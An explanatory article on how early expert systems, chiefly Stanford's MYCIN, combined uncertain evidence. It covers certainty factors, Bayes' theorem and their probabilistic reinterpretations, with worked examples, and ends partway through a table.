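# Combining uncertain evidence in early expert systems: certainty factors, belief functions and probability over hierarchies of hypotheses

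## Expert systems and the problem of uncertain evidence

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions in a specialist field, such as medicine or chemistry, using knowledge its builders obtained from human experts. Artificial intelligence researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and many of these programs stored the knowledge as if-then rules. Strict logic suited much of this knowledge poorly, because a specialist's rule may hold only most of the time, the facts of a case may be doubtful, and two sound rules may favor different answers. A program that gives advice under these conditions needs a way to weigh evidence. Researchers proposed several numerical schemes for this in the 1970s and 1980s, and disagreed about them.

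Much of the disagreement grew out of one program, MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began to build in the early 1970s. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) later collected the group's papers in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, wrote his dissertation on MYCIN. Bruce Buchanan brought experience in artificial intelligence, and the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline supplied the medical knowledge.

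### What MYCIN had to decide

MYCIN advised physicians on which antibiotic to give a patient with an infection. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides this task into four steps. The physician first decides whether the infection is significant, since bacteria live harmlessly on the skin and in the throat and can also contaminate a sample. The physician then identifies the organism, or at least the range of organisms it could be, lists the drugs that could work, and chooses from them based on the patient's age, allergies and kidney function.

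The difficulty is mostly that a laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism definitely, and a very ill patient cannot wait that long. So the physician bases treatment on early clues: whether the bacteria are gram-positive or gram-negative (two broad classes that a staining test tells apart), whether they are rods or spheres, whether they grow without oxygen, and what the patient's history suggests. Many physicians did this badly. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti, in which a panel of experts reviewed the treatment of 340 hospital patients on antimicrobial drugs and judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

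### Rules, triples and chaining backwards

MYCIN had two main parts, a knowledge base that held the rules and an inference engine that decided which rules to apply and when. The knowledge base grew to about 500 rules, as van Melle reports in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. Rule 036 is typical. If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*.

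The program stored facts about the patient as triples of an object, an attribute and a value. For example, ORGANISM-1 is an object, its identity is an attribute, and *Pseudomonas* is one possible value. A rule's premise tested triples that the program already held, and its conclusion added a new one.

The engine worked backwards from the question to the data. Suppose the current goal is the identity of ORGANISM-1. MYCIN retrieved every rule that draws a conclusion about identity, including Rule 036, and checked the premises. If it did not yet have the organism's shape, finding the shape became a subgoal, and the program looked for rules that draw conclusions about shape. If no rule could supply the answer, it asked the physician. If the physician did not know, MYCIN ignored the rule that needed the answer. It also skipped any rule with a premise already known to be false. For example, a rule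 for streptococcus, which requires a spherical organism, never ran on a rod. Working backwards kept the dialogue on one line of reasoning at a time, whereas forward chaining starts from the data and draws whatever conclusions follow.

In a sample consultation that van Melle reproduces, the patient is a 55-year-old man with gram-negative rods in his blood. When MYCIN asked where the organism had probably entered the body, the physician answered the gastrointestinal tract and typed a 6 after it to mark the answer as uncertain. After about fifty questions, MYCIN printed four probable identities and recommended gentamicin, a single drug that covers all four. MYCIN only had to list the organisms that were too likely or too dangerous to leave untreated, without settling on one.

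### Why DENDRAL managed without numbers

MYCIN took its reliance on rules largely from DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program, according to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*. DENDRAL helped chemists work out the structure of an unknown compound from the data of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks up a sample with high-energy electrons and records the fragments. DENDRAL's rules were categorical, meaning that each conclusion either followed or did not, and its builders had nested them so that contradictory evidence never came up.

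*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that Cohen and Axline used phrases like "suggests" or "lends credence to" when they talked about infections, rather than categorical statements. They could state individual rules, but no overall scheme for nesting categorical rules emerged. The program therefore had to select the relevant rules during a consultation and add up the evidence they gave for and against each hypothesis.

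*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* speculates that chemistry escaped the problem because biological systems are inherently more complex than artificial ones. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the chemistry was uncertain too. According to a footnote in the same chapter, DENDRAL's model largely ignored the statistical nature of what happens in a mass spectrometer, an uncertainty its builders could safely leave out.

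MYCIN's builders let a rule draw its conclusion with a degree of certainty, and they added a fourth element to each triple to record the degree of belief in that fact. An attribute could then have several competing values. In one exchange MYCIN listed the identity of an organism as *E. coli* (.74), *Bacteroides* (.7), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.4) and several others. These numbers are certainty factors, a measure that the MYCIN group devised after first trying to use probability. They cannot be probabilities, because an organism has only one identity and the first seven numbers on the list add up to about 2.5.

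### Bayes' theorem on a small example

Probability was the obvious first choice because most medical diagnosis programs of the time already combined evidence with Bayes' theorem. Using the theorem requires a complete list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. This list is called a frame of discernment, or frame, and is written Θ. In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Gordon and Shortliffe use the example of cholestatic jaundice, a yellowing of the skin that occurs when bile does not flow properly from the liver. Their frame has four causes, and adding oral contraceptives makes five: hepatitis (H), cirrhosis (C), oral contraceptives (O), gallstones (G) and pancreatic cancer (P). Jaundice has other causes too, and Gordon and Shortliffe acknowledge that their own version is simplified.

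Each cause has a prior probability, which is its probability before the physician considers a given finding, and a posterior probability, which is its probability afterwards. For example, the finding might be a scan that shows widened bile ducts, which is likely if something is blocking the duct outside the liver and unlikely if the disease is inside the liver. The figures below are illustrative, not clinical.

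| Cause | Prior | Probability of widened ducts given this cause | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis (H) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Cirrhosis (C) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Oral contraceptives (O) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gallstones (G) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Pancreatic cancer (P) | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

Each value in the last column is the prior multiplied by the probability next to it, then divided by 0.30, the sum of the five products. For gallstones that is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60.

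The same theorem has a second form that is easier to apply step by step. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior of 0.2 means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio, λ, is how many times more probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

λ = P(finding | hypothesis) / P(finding | not the hypothesis)

posterior odds = λ × prior odds

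The probability of widened ducts is 0.9 given gallstones. Given any other cause, it is the average over the four rivals, weighted by their priors, which is 0.12 / 0.8 = 0.15. So λ = 0.9 / 0.15 = 6. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by λ gives 1.5, which is a probability of 0.6, as in the table. A λ above 1 raises belief, a λ below 1 lowers it, and a λ of 1 leaves it unchanged. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and Szolovits notes in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics* that many early medical programs scored diseases by adding points.

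### The price of leaving out independence

With a second finding, the tempting step is to multiply by its λ as well. This is legitimate only under an assumption. Two findings are conditionally independent given a hypothesis if, once the truth of the hypothesis is known, learning one of them tells nothing about the other:

P(S₁ and S₂ | D) = P(S₁ | D) × P(S₂ | D)

Multiplying likelihood ratios requires this condition to hold both when D is true and when D is false. Suppose the physician orders a second scan of the same ducts on another machine, and the two machines always agree. The second scan adds no information, so the probability of gallstones should stay at 0.6, but multiplying by 6 again gives odds of 9 and a probability of 0.9.

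Programs of the period mostly assumed independence anyway, because without it they needed far too many probabilities. Suppose there are 20 findings, each present or absent, and the five causes of jaundice. With independence, the program needs one probability for each finding under each cause, 100 in all, plus the priors. Without it, the program needs a probability for every combination of findings under every cause. There are 2²⁰ combinations, and since the probabilities under each cause sum to 1, that means 1,048,575 numbers per cause, or more than five million in all. No expert could estimate these, and no hospital had the records to calculate them. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, physicians seldom made more than intuitive use of even the simple statistics that hospitals did hold, such as the share of *E. coli* samples sensitive to gentamicin.

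Szolovits reports that the simplified method, which assumes conditional independence and that the patient has exactly one disease from a known list, was nicknamed "Idiot Bayes". He considers the one-disease assumption a minor problem for acute illness, because two unrelated acute diseases rarely occur together, but often wrong for chronic illness. If the patient's disease is not on the list, the diagnosis will be wrong whatever the evidence. Adding "other" to the list is hard because nobody can say what its prior is or which symptoms it produces.

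He also points out a problem that he says a number of papers overlooked. A likelihood ratio compares a hypothesis with its negation, and when there are several rivals, the negation is a mixture of them whose proportions change as evidence comes in. Suppose a second finding has the same probabilities as the widened ducts and is independent of them given each of the five causes. The first finding has already reduced the combined probability of hepatitis, cirrhosis and oral contraceptives to about 0.12. Most of the remaining probability against gallstones is on pancreatic cancer, which makes the second finding almost as likely as gallstones do. The second finding's λ is therefore about 1.5 instead of 6, and it raises the probability of gallstones only from 0.60 to 0.69. A program that stores one fixed λ with each rule will get this wrong, even though the findings are independent given each disease.

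### Evidence that points to a group

The widened ducts are strong evidence that the trouble lies outside the liver, but they barely help distinguish between the two causes there. The arithmetic for gallstones alone does not show this. Physicians often reason about such groups of causes. In MYCIN's field, for example, a gram-negative stain narrows the candidates to one large class of bacteria.

To allow for this, Gordon and Shortliffe use "hypothesis" for any set of candidates from the frame. A set with one member, such as {H}, is a singleton. A larger set stands for the claim that the true answer is somewhere among its members. A frame with n candidates has 2ⁿ subsets, so the five causes of jaundice give 32, or 31 without the empty set, which cannot be true. Few of these interest a clinician. Nobody has a name for "cirrhosis or gallstones". The sets that do matter form a hypothesis tree,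 a hierarchy in which each set below the top lies inside exactly one parent:

- Θ = {H, C, O, G, P}, cholestatic jaundice
  - HCO, causes inside the liver: H, C, O
  - GP, causes outside the liver: G, P

The tree has eight of the 31 possible sets, counting the five singletons. This is a large reduction, but some evidence supports sets that are not in the tree. For example, a test that counts against hepatitis supports the set {C, O, G, P}.

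Any method for reasoning over such a tree needs a rule for combining pieces of evidence, including pieces that bear on sets of different sizes or contradict one another. It must also determine how much of the belief in a group passes down to each member. Bayes' theorem determines this division exactly. In the table, widened ducts raise GP from 0.30 to 0.88, which splits into 0.60 for gallstones and 0.28 for pancreatic cancer. The split is about two to one almost entirely because the priors were two to one, since the scan hardly favored either cause. A physician who trusts those priors should accept the result, but one who has no idea which cause is more common still has to enter some pair of numbers. The usual choice is equal shares, and Gordon and Shortliffe object that this presents a lack of knowledge as knowledge that the two causes are equally likely.

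## How MYCIN combined evidence with certainty factors

MYCIN's builders stopped treating the numbers on their rules as probabilities partly because experts rejected what that implied. One rule concludes, with a strength of 0.7, that an organism is a streptococcus if it is gram-positive, spherical and grows in chains. If 0.7 is a probability, the probability that the organism is something else must be 0.3. The expert behind the rule accepted the 0.7 but not the 0.3, because all the findings supported streptococcus. Shortliffe and Buchanan, who published their model of certainty factors in 1975, called this Paradox 1.

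The paradox comes from confusing the probability of a hypothesis with how much the evidence changes that probability. Suppose the probability that the organism is a streptococcus is 0.1 before the findings and 0.7 after them. The probability of "not streptococcus" then falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so the findings count heavily against it, as the expert insisted. A certainty factor (CF) is a number from -1 to 1 that measures this change.

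### Measures of belief and disbelief

The 1975 model defines two quantities for a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e. The measure of belief, MB, is the proportion by which e reduces doubt about h, and the measure of disbelief, MD, is the proportion by which e reduces belief in h.

MB(h, e) = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)) if e raises the probability of h, otherwise 0

MD(h, e) = (P(h) − P(h | e)) / P(h) if e lowers the probability of h, otherwise 0

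CF(h, e) = MB(h, e) − MD(h, e)

Here P(h) is the prior probability and P(h | e) the posterior. A single piece of evidence cannot both raise and lower a probability, so at least one of the two measures is 0 until several rules have contributed. Applied to the jaundice example and the scan that shows widened bile ducts, the definitions give these values:

| Cause | Prior | Posterior | MB | MD | CF |
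|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.83 | -0.83 |
| Cirrhosis | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.83 | -0.83 |
| Oral contraceptives | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.83 | -0.83 |
| Gallstones | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The three causes inside the liver each lose five sixths of their probability, so they share a CF of -0.83. The scan hardly distinguishes between gallstones and pancreatic cancer, but they get quite different CFs, mostly because the prior for gallstones was twice as high. A CF that fits these definitions therefore depends on a prior, even though the person who states the CF never mentions one.

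The definitions also resolve Paradox 1. The probability that the cause is not gallstones falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which gives an MD of 0.5 and a CF of -0.5. In general, the CF of "not h" is the CF of h with its sign reversed, so a rule that gives streptococcus a CF of 0.7 gives "not streptococcus" a CF of -0.7 rather than 0.3.

The experts at Stanford stated CFs directly instead of calculating them from priors and posteriors in this way. The formal definitions owe much to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who was on Shortliffe's thesis committee and urged him to relate the numbers to probability theory. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Suppes also asked whether the group was modeling how physicians do think or how they ought to think. The group replied that it was doing neither, and that it wanted a program that made good decisions and that physicians could follow.

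### Combining and chaining rules

Suppose one rule has given a hypothesis a CF of X, and another rule then supports the same hypothesis with a CF of Y. The new total is

Z = X + Y(1 − X)

When two rules support the same hypothesis, the second removes a fraction of the remaining doubt equal to its own certainty factor (CF). Rules with CFs of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, in either order. Evidence against the hypothesis accumulates the same way in a separate total. The 1975 version of MYCIN kept both totals for each hypothesis, a measure of belief (MB) and a measure of disbelief (MD), and subtracted MD from MB to get the hypothesis's CF.

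Shortliffe and Buchanan could not derive this function from their definitions and offered it as an approximation. If the definitions are followed exactly, the result depends on the order of the evidence. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013; first published in 1986) shows that two pieces of evidence with certainty factors of 0.7 and -0.5 change a prior probability of 0.4 to 0.41 if the 0.7 comes first, and to 0.76 if the -0.5 comes first.

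When the conclusion of one rule was a condition in the next, MYCIN multiplied the CF of the second rule by the CF of its premise. If the premise was disbelieved on balance, the rule contributed nothing. The CF of a premise was the lowest of its conditions' CFs if they were joined with "and", and the highest if they were joined with "or".

MYCIN's use of the minimum certainty for conditions joined by "and" can give a value that is too high. Three independent conditions that each have a probability of 0.6 are all true only about 22% of the time, but MYCIN would assign the combination 0.6. The minimum is reasonable if the conditions tend to be true or false together, and too high if they do not.

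### The 0.2 threshold

Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes the test that most rule conditions used. The test compared a stored value with the value the rule required, and succeeded only if the CF of that value was above 0.2. It then returned the CF, so that MYCIN could distinguish a well-supported condition from a barely supported one. If the test failed, MYCIN treated the condition as false and abandoned the rule.

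The threshold of 0.2 kept MYCIN from following up very weak leads, which could set off a long chain of further rules and questions to the physician. It also dropped rules that could contribute little, since a rule with a premise of 0.2 can add at most 0.2 to its conclusion. The group chose the value by trial and did not regard it as part of the theory. The threshold does create a jump, because with a rule of 0.8, a premise of 0.20 adds nothing to the conclusion, while a premise of 0.21 adds about 0.17.

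The threshold applied to a rule's premise, not to the certainty factor the expert had assigned to the rule. A rule with a certainty factor of 0.05 could therefore still contribute, which later caused an argument.

Because most rules left some doubt, MYCIN normally had to try every rule that bore on a question, unless one reached a conclusion with a CF of 1. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains that the group changed the program to first try the rules that could reach certainty, and to skip the rest if one of them succeeded. For an attribute with only one true value, such as an organism's identity, a CF of 1 for one value also set the CFs of all other values to -1. Support for one organism with a CF below 1 did not change the CFs of the others.

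### A short consultation

MYCIN treated a physician's answer as certain unless the physician typed a whole number from -10 to 10 after it, which the program divided by 10 to get a certainty factor. Shortliffe explains that whole numbers were easier to type and discouraged physicians from thinking of the values as probabilities.

The physician reports that the organism is gram-negative, probably a rod (8), and probably able to grow in air (6). The table's rule for these findings is one of MYCIN's own. Its conclusion is that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The other three rules are invented to show the rest of the arithmetic.

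| Rule | CF of the premise | CF of the rule | Contribution | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram-negative, and a rod, and grows in air: Enterobacteriaceae | lowest of 1, 0.8, 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Entered through the gut (0.6): Enterobacteriaceae | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.48 + 0.30 × 0.52 = 0.64 |
| Enterobacteriaceae, and either bowel surgery (0.9) or a urinary catheter (0.4): *E. coli* | lowest of 0.64 and 0.9 = 0.64 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
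| A laboratory finding against *E. coli* | 1 | -0.3 | -0.30 | 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 |

The third rule shows chaining. One of its conditions uses the total of 0.64 for the family, so MYCIN must try all the rules about the family before applying this one. Working backwards from the goal ensures this order.

The last rule lowers the CF for *E. coli* from 0.45 to 0.15, below the threshold. Any later rule with "the organism is *E. coli*" as a condition will fail, as it would with no evidence for *E. coli* at all. To decide which organisms to treat, MYCIN ranked the candidates and cut the list at the largest gap between their CFs.

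### Many weak rules

Each supporting rule removes part of the remaining doubt, so n rules with the same CF of c give a total of 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. Ten rules of 0.1 therefore reach 0.65, and thirty reach 0.96. Ten rules of 0.3 reach 0.97. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* credits Mitch Model with observing that many weak rules can add up to near certainty. He was studying whether CFs would suit HASP/SIAP, a program for interpreting sonar signals. A builder could have added damping, but the MYCIN group never needed it for infectious disease.

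Thirty separate clues that all point the same way should push the total towards 1. The total becomes too high when the rules partly repeat the same clue, as with the two scans of the same bile ducts.

In 1976, the physician Victor Yu wrote MYCIN's rules for meningitis. Each clinical sign of meningitis is weak evidence on its own, so Yu gave many rules CFs of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 and relied on them to add up. Passing the 0.2 threshold takes five rules at 0.05 (four give a combined CF of 0.19 and five give 0.23), three at 0.10, or two at 0.15.

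Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, objected by e-mail. MYCIN treated a conclusion as unknown if its total certainty was 0.2 or less, and Clancey could not see how an observation too weak to establish anything could be evidence. Clancey also doubted that an expert could give such an observation a weight that held in every context. Yu replied that the premises were independent, and that separate rules covered subtle clinical situations that the program would otherwise miss.

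A few days later Clancey accepted that a rule with a certainty factor below 0.2 is as legitimate as any other, as long as its premise and those of other rules, taken together, provide no evidence beyond what the formula gives by combining them. This condition does not depend on the size of the certainty factors, and it is hard to check because an expert would have to consider every combination of rules that might succeed together.

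### One rule or three

MYCIN did not allow a rule whose whole premise was a list of alternatives, so "if A or B or C, then D" had to become three rules, one for each condition. These forms are equivalent in ordinary logic but not with CFs.

Suppose the rule has a CF of 0.6 and all three conditions are certain. A single rule gives D a CF of 0.6, since the highest CF among the conditions is 1. Three separate rules, each with a CF of 0.6, together give D a CF of 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94. Carli Scott of the MYCIN group pointed out that the builders could write the single rule by wrapping the alternatives inside an "and" with only one member. Whether D got 0.6 or 0.94 therefore depended on how someone wrote the rule.

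Adjusting the numbers can make the two forms agree, but only for one pattern of findings. Three rules with certainty factors of 0.26 each give about 0.6 when all three conditions hold. If only A holds, they give 0.26, while the single rule still gives 0.6.

The mismatch comes from two different assumptions about overlap. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) give the probability that at least one of two events occurs as the larger of their probabilities, x and y, if one event contains the other, and as x + y − xy if they are independent. MYCIN used the maximum within a rule and x + y − xy between rules, so putting conditions in one rule or in separate rules implied a claim about how far they overlap, which the expert may never have considered. The group left this alone too, because the difference did not matter in any of their cases.

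### Rivals that add up to more than 1

Under the definitions, the positive CFs of mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1. They add up to 0.7 in the jaundice table, but to about 2.5 in the previous section's list of organisms. Shortliffe admitted in an internal memo that the group often found this limit broken.

This happened because experts assigned each rule a CF without checking the CFs of rules for other organisms, and the combining function raised each organism's total separately. The CFs on such a list can rank the candidates, at least roughly, but they no longer fit the definition in the 1975 paper.

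### One contrary rule

The failure that led to a change in the program involved evidence on both sides. Suppose eight or nine rules support an organism, with CFs between 0.4 and 0.8. Their combined MB is about 0.999. Then one rule against the organism succeeds with a CF of 0.8:

CF = MB − MD = 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199

This is just below the threshold, so MYCIN would treat the organism as unsupported. Additional favorable evidence would not help. MB can never exceed 1, so one contrary rule of 0.8 keeps the CF at or below 0.2, however many rules favor the organism. Likewise, one favorable rule can offset a great deal of contrary evidence. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that this occasionally led MYCIN to incorrect conclusions.

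The problem arises because MB cannot exceed 1. Raising MB from 0.99 to 0.999 removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt but raises the CF by only 0.009. Subtracting MD from MB nevertheless treats equal steps on this scale as equal amounts of evidence.

The separate totals were also a nuisance, because MYCIN had to store two numbers for every hypothesis. It could not keep a single running CF and subtract from it, because the result would then depend on the order of the rules. For example, if two rules each support a hypothesis at 0.8 and a third opposes it at 0.8, separate totals give 0.96 − 0.8 = 0.16. With a running CF, if the opposing rule came second, it would cancel the first rule exactly, and the remaining rule would bring the CF back to 0.8.

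### Van Melle's revised formula

Bill van Melle replaced the function in about 1977, and the group adopted the change in EMYCIN, the version of MYCIN without its medical rules that others could use to build expert systems in new fields. The rule for two CFs with the same sign stayed as it was. For CFs with opposite signs, the sum is now divided by whatever the weaker of the two leaves over:

combined CF = (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|))

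For the case above this gives 0.199 / 0.2 = 0.995. The conclusion about the organism remains almost certain, though slightly less so than before. When the evidence for and against is nearly equal, it still nearly cancels out. The table compares the two formulas on the cases in this section and on 0.55 against 0.5, which *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* also works out.

| Evidence for | Evidence against | 1975 formula | Revised formula |
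|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.8 | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| 0.96 (two rules of 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 (*E. coli* in the consultation) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The revised formula gives 0.80 when two rules of strength 0.8 support a hypothesis and one of the same strength opposes it. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, so MYCIN could store a single CF for each hypothesis. In the consultation, the formula raises the CF for *E. coli* to 0.21, just above the threshold, so MYCIN can again use the rules that depend on *E. coli*.

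Tammet and colleagues show why the order no longer matters. If each CF of size x is converted to −ln(1 − x), with a minus sign for contrary evidence, combining CFs is plain addition. For example, 0.999 becomes 6.9 and a contrary 0.8 becomes −1.6. Their sum is 5.3, which converts back to 0.995. A contrary rule of 0.8 now cancels one supporting rule of 0.8 and leaves the others unchanged. The only exception is a hypothesis that one rule proves (1) and another disproves (−1). The formula then divides zero by zero, so any value a program returns is set by a separate convention.

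By the time Heckerman described certainty factors in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, they had become the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, and van Melle's function was the standard way to combine them.

The revision does not help when rules interact. Clancey illustrated this in 1976 with three rules about whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain supports rain at 0.1, many clouds support it at 0.1, and summer counts against it at -0.9. On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the 1975 formula gives -0.71. Clancey's judgment was 0.5, because clouds and a rain forecast mean much more in a season when one expects neither. The revised formula gives -0.88, which is further from his judgment. No formula that uses only the three numbers could do better in general, because they don't include how the meaning of the clouds depends on the season.

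### What else went into a certainty factor

Some of MYCIN's CFs were based on statistics. For example, the rules relating the cause of meningitis to the patient's age drew on published studies of how common each cause is. Most of the others mixed an estimate of probability with a judgment about what was at stake.

MYCIN's rule for burns suggested treating for *Pseudomonas* and left out the other organisms that can infect a patient with burns. *Pseudomonas* is aggressive, often fatal, and resistant to most common antibiotics. The experts gave it more weight than its frequency alone would justify because a physician who fails to treat it may lose the patient.

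MYCIN also had special rules that could serve this purpose, in which the same attribute appears in both the premise and the conclusion. Rule 040 applies if the organism came from the blood, if it may be *Pseudomonas*, and if the patient has ecthyma gangrenosum, a skin lesion typical of that infection. It then adds evidence of 0.8 for *Pseudomonas*. The rule was partly meant to keep MYCIN from asking about a rare lesion without reason. Such rules could also raise the ranking of a dangerous organism once there was any sign of it. MYCIN ran them after all the ordinary rules so that they started from a settled total. Shortliffe notes that if two of them succeeded for the same question, their order could still affect the result.

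Decision theory keeps the probability of an infection separate from the harm of missing it, and a program multiplies the two only when it chooses a treatment. In MYCIN, a rule's CF already combined them when the rule fired. This works reasonably well if the CF goes straight into the list of organisms to treat. It is misleading if the CF becomes a premise for another conclusion, because a number that is high because of danger then counts as strong evidence about what the organism is. The group saw part of this problem in the 1976 discussions, when Buchanan asked for a clear division between two attributes, an organism's identity and the set of organisms that treatment should cover, partly to clarify the basis of MYCIN's recommendations.

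A CF could also express the expert's doubt about the rule itself. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* says that 0.2 might mean a fairly exact 20% increase in probability, or a link that the expert was only 20% sure existed. MYCIN could not tell these apart. The experts do not seem to have measured finely in any case. Apart from rules that were certain, the CFs clustered around 0.8 and 0.2, and very few were negative. The MYCIN group suspected that 0.8 felt less binding than 0.9, and that people prefer to state evidence in positive terms.

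Jan Aikins, another member of the group, doubted that experts could agree on exact values. A Stanford professor of infectious diseases had told Aikins that even if Stanford's specialists settled on the right CFs, those on the East Coast would probably not accept them. Aikins feared that strict definitions would only invite such disagreement, and wanted CFs to remain a commonsense guide to how far a physician could trust a rule. Yu answered that the program needed the disagreement. If a physician elsewhere had data that contradicted a rule, the group ought to know, since patients' lives depended on the advice. Shortliffe's group also considered a model that would have required a prior probability for each hypothesis as well as a CF for each rule. It never built that model, mainly because MYCIN was already making good decisions. Clancey's later experiments indicated that these decisions seldom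 depended on the exact CFs.

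## What certainty factors assume about probability

Shortliffe and Buchanan offered certainty factors (CFs) as an alternative to probability theory. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that much of the model follows from ordinary probability theory if pieces of evidence are assumed to be independent. Anyone who uses the formulas therefore makes an assumption of this kind, knowingly or not, that is stronger than the one behind "Idiot Bayes".

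### What Adams derived

Bayes' theorem gives a second way to write the measures of belief (MB) and disbelief (MD):

1 − MB(h, e) = P(e | not h) / P(e)

1 − MD(h, e) = P(e | h) / P(e)

Suppose two findings, e₁ and e₂, both support h, and suppose that they are independent among all patients and also among the patients who do not have h. The probability of seeing both findings is then a product in each group, so the ratios multiply:

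1 − MB(h, e₁ and e₂) = (1 − MB(h, e₁)) × (1 − MB(h, e₂))

This is a rearrangement of MYCIN's formula for two supporting rules. The formula for two opposing rules follows in the same way if the findings are independent among all patients and among patients who have h.

An expert who accepts these assumptions can no longer choose the numbers freely. In Adams's example, a disease has a prior probability of 1/11 and a first finding has an MB of 0.7, which raises the probability to 8/11. If the findings are independent among all patients and among those with the disease, each finding multiplies the probability by a fixed factor. The first finding's factor is 8. The second's can be at most 11/8, because the probability cannot exceed 1, so its MB must be less than 0.04. An expert who gave the second finding an MB of 0.5 would contradict the assumption without noticing. If one finding proves the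 disease, no independent finding can have any diagnostic value.

The assumptions are this strict because two findings that both point to gallstones tend to turn up in the same people, those with gallstones. The findings may well be independent among people with gallstones and among people without them, but then they are not independent in the two groups combined. A program with evidence both for and against a hypothesis needs independence in all three populations. Van der Gaag points out in *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory* that Adams overlooked this, and that all three conditions can hold only if the hypothesis is already certain to be true or false, or if one of the findings has no bearing on it.

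Adams also found that CFs can rank hypotheses wrongly. Suppose the evidence raises one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first is still more probable, but its CF is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, while the second's is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. These hypotheses are not mutually exclusive, since their posteriors add up to 1.7, but the same error can occur with hypotheses that are. If one organism goes from 0.50 to 0.52 and another from 0.10 to 0.40, their CFs are 0.04 and 0.33, and MYCIN would drop the more probable organism from its list. Equal priors would prevent the problem, as Adams notes, but infections do not have equal priors. Nobody can tell how often this happened in MYCIN, because its experts gave CFs without priors.

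Van der Gaag proved that a natural set of assumptions justifies multiplying the CF of a rule by the CF of its premise, contrary to Adams's claim that none does. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 400 show a finding, 200 of those 400 have some condition, and 100 of those 200 have a disease, with no cases of the condition or the disease outside these groups. The finding supports the condition with an MB of 0.375, and the condition supports the disease with an MB of 0.444. Their product is 0.167, which is also the MB of the disease calculated directly from the finding. The nesting of the groups is essential, but few chains of medical reasoning are nested so neatly.

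The rules for "and" and "or" have no such justification. If two hypotheses exclude each other, their conjunction is false whatever the evidence, but MYCIN gave it the lower of the two CFs. Adams did not think these rules mattered much in practice. Van der Gaag disagreed, because MYCIN used them whenever a premise had more than one condition, as most did.

Adams thought MYCIN performed well anyway probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and warned that the method would work less well in many other fields.

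### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

Heckerman started from the other end. The 1975 definition contradicts MYCIN's combining functions, since it makes the result depend on the order of the evidence and the functions do not. Heckerman therefore gave up the definition and kept the properties that CFs were meant to have. The order and grouping of the evidence should not matter. A CF of 0 should change nothing, a CF of 1 or -1 should settle the question, and equal and opposite CFs should cancel. Finally, the CF of a finding should not depend on what else is already known. Heckerman then looked for functions of the prior and posterior probability that have all these properties, and showed that they are the increasing functions of the likelihood ratio, λ. One of them reproduces MYCIN's revised formula exactly:

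CF = 1 − 1/λ if λ is at least 1

CF = λ − 1 if λ is below 1

We can check this by inverting the definition to get the likelihood ratio λ, which is 1 / (1 − X) for a positive CF of X and 1 + X for a negative CF of X. If two findings are conditionally independent given h and also given "not h", Bayes' theorem multiplies their likelihood ratios. The three cases to check are two positive CFs, two negative CFs, and one of each.

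- **Both CFs positive.** The product is λ = 1 / ((1 − X)(1 − Y)), so the combined CF is 1 − (1 − X)(1 − Y) = X + Y − XY.
- **Both negative.** The product is λ = (1 + X)(1 + Y), so the combined CF is (1 + X)(1 + Y) − 1 = X + Y + XY.
- **X positive and Y negative.** The product is λ = (1 − |Y|) / (1 − X). If X is at least |Y|, then λ is at least 1 and the combined CF is 1 − (1 − X) / (1 − |Y|) = (X + Y) / (1 − |Y|). If X is smaller than |Y|, it is (1 − |Y|) / (1 − X) − 1 = (X + Y) / (1 − X).

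In the mixed case the denominator is always 1 minus the smaller of the two absolute values, as in van Melle's revised formula, which is in effect Bayes' theorem.

A CF read in this way measures the strength of the evidence, and the posterior also depends on where the hypothesis started:

| CF | λ | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 | Posterior from a prior of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
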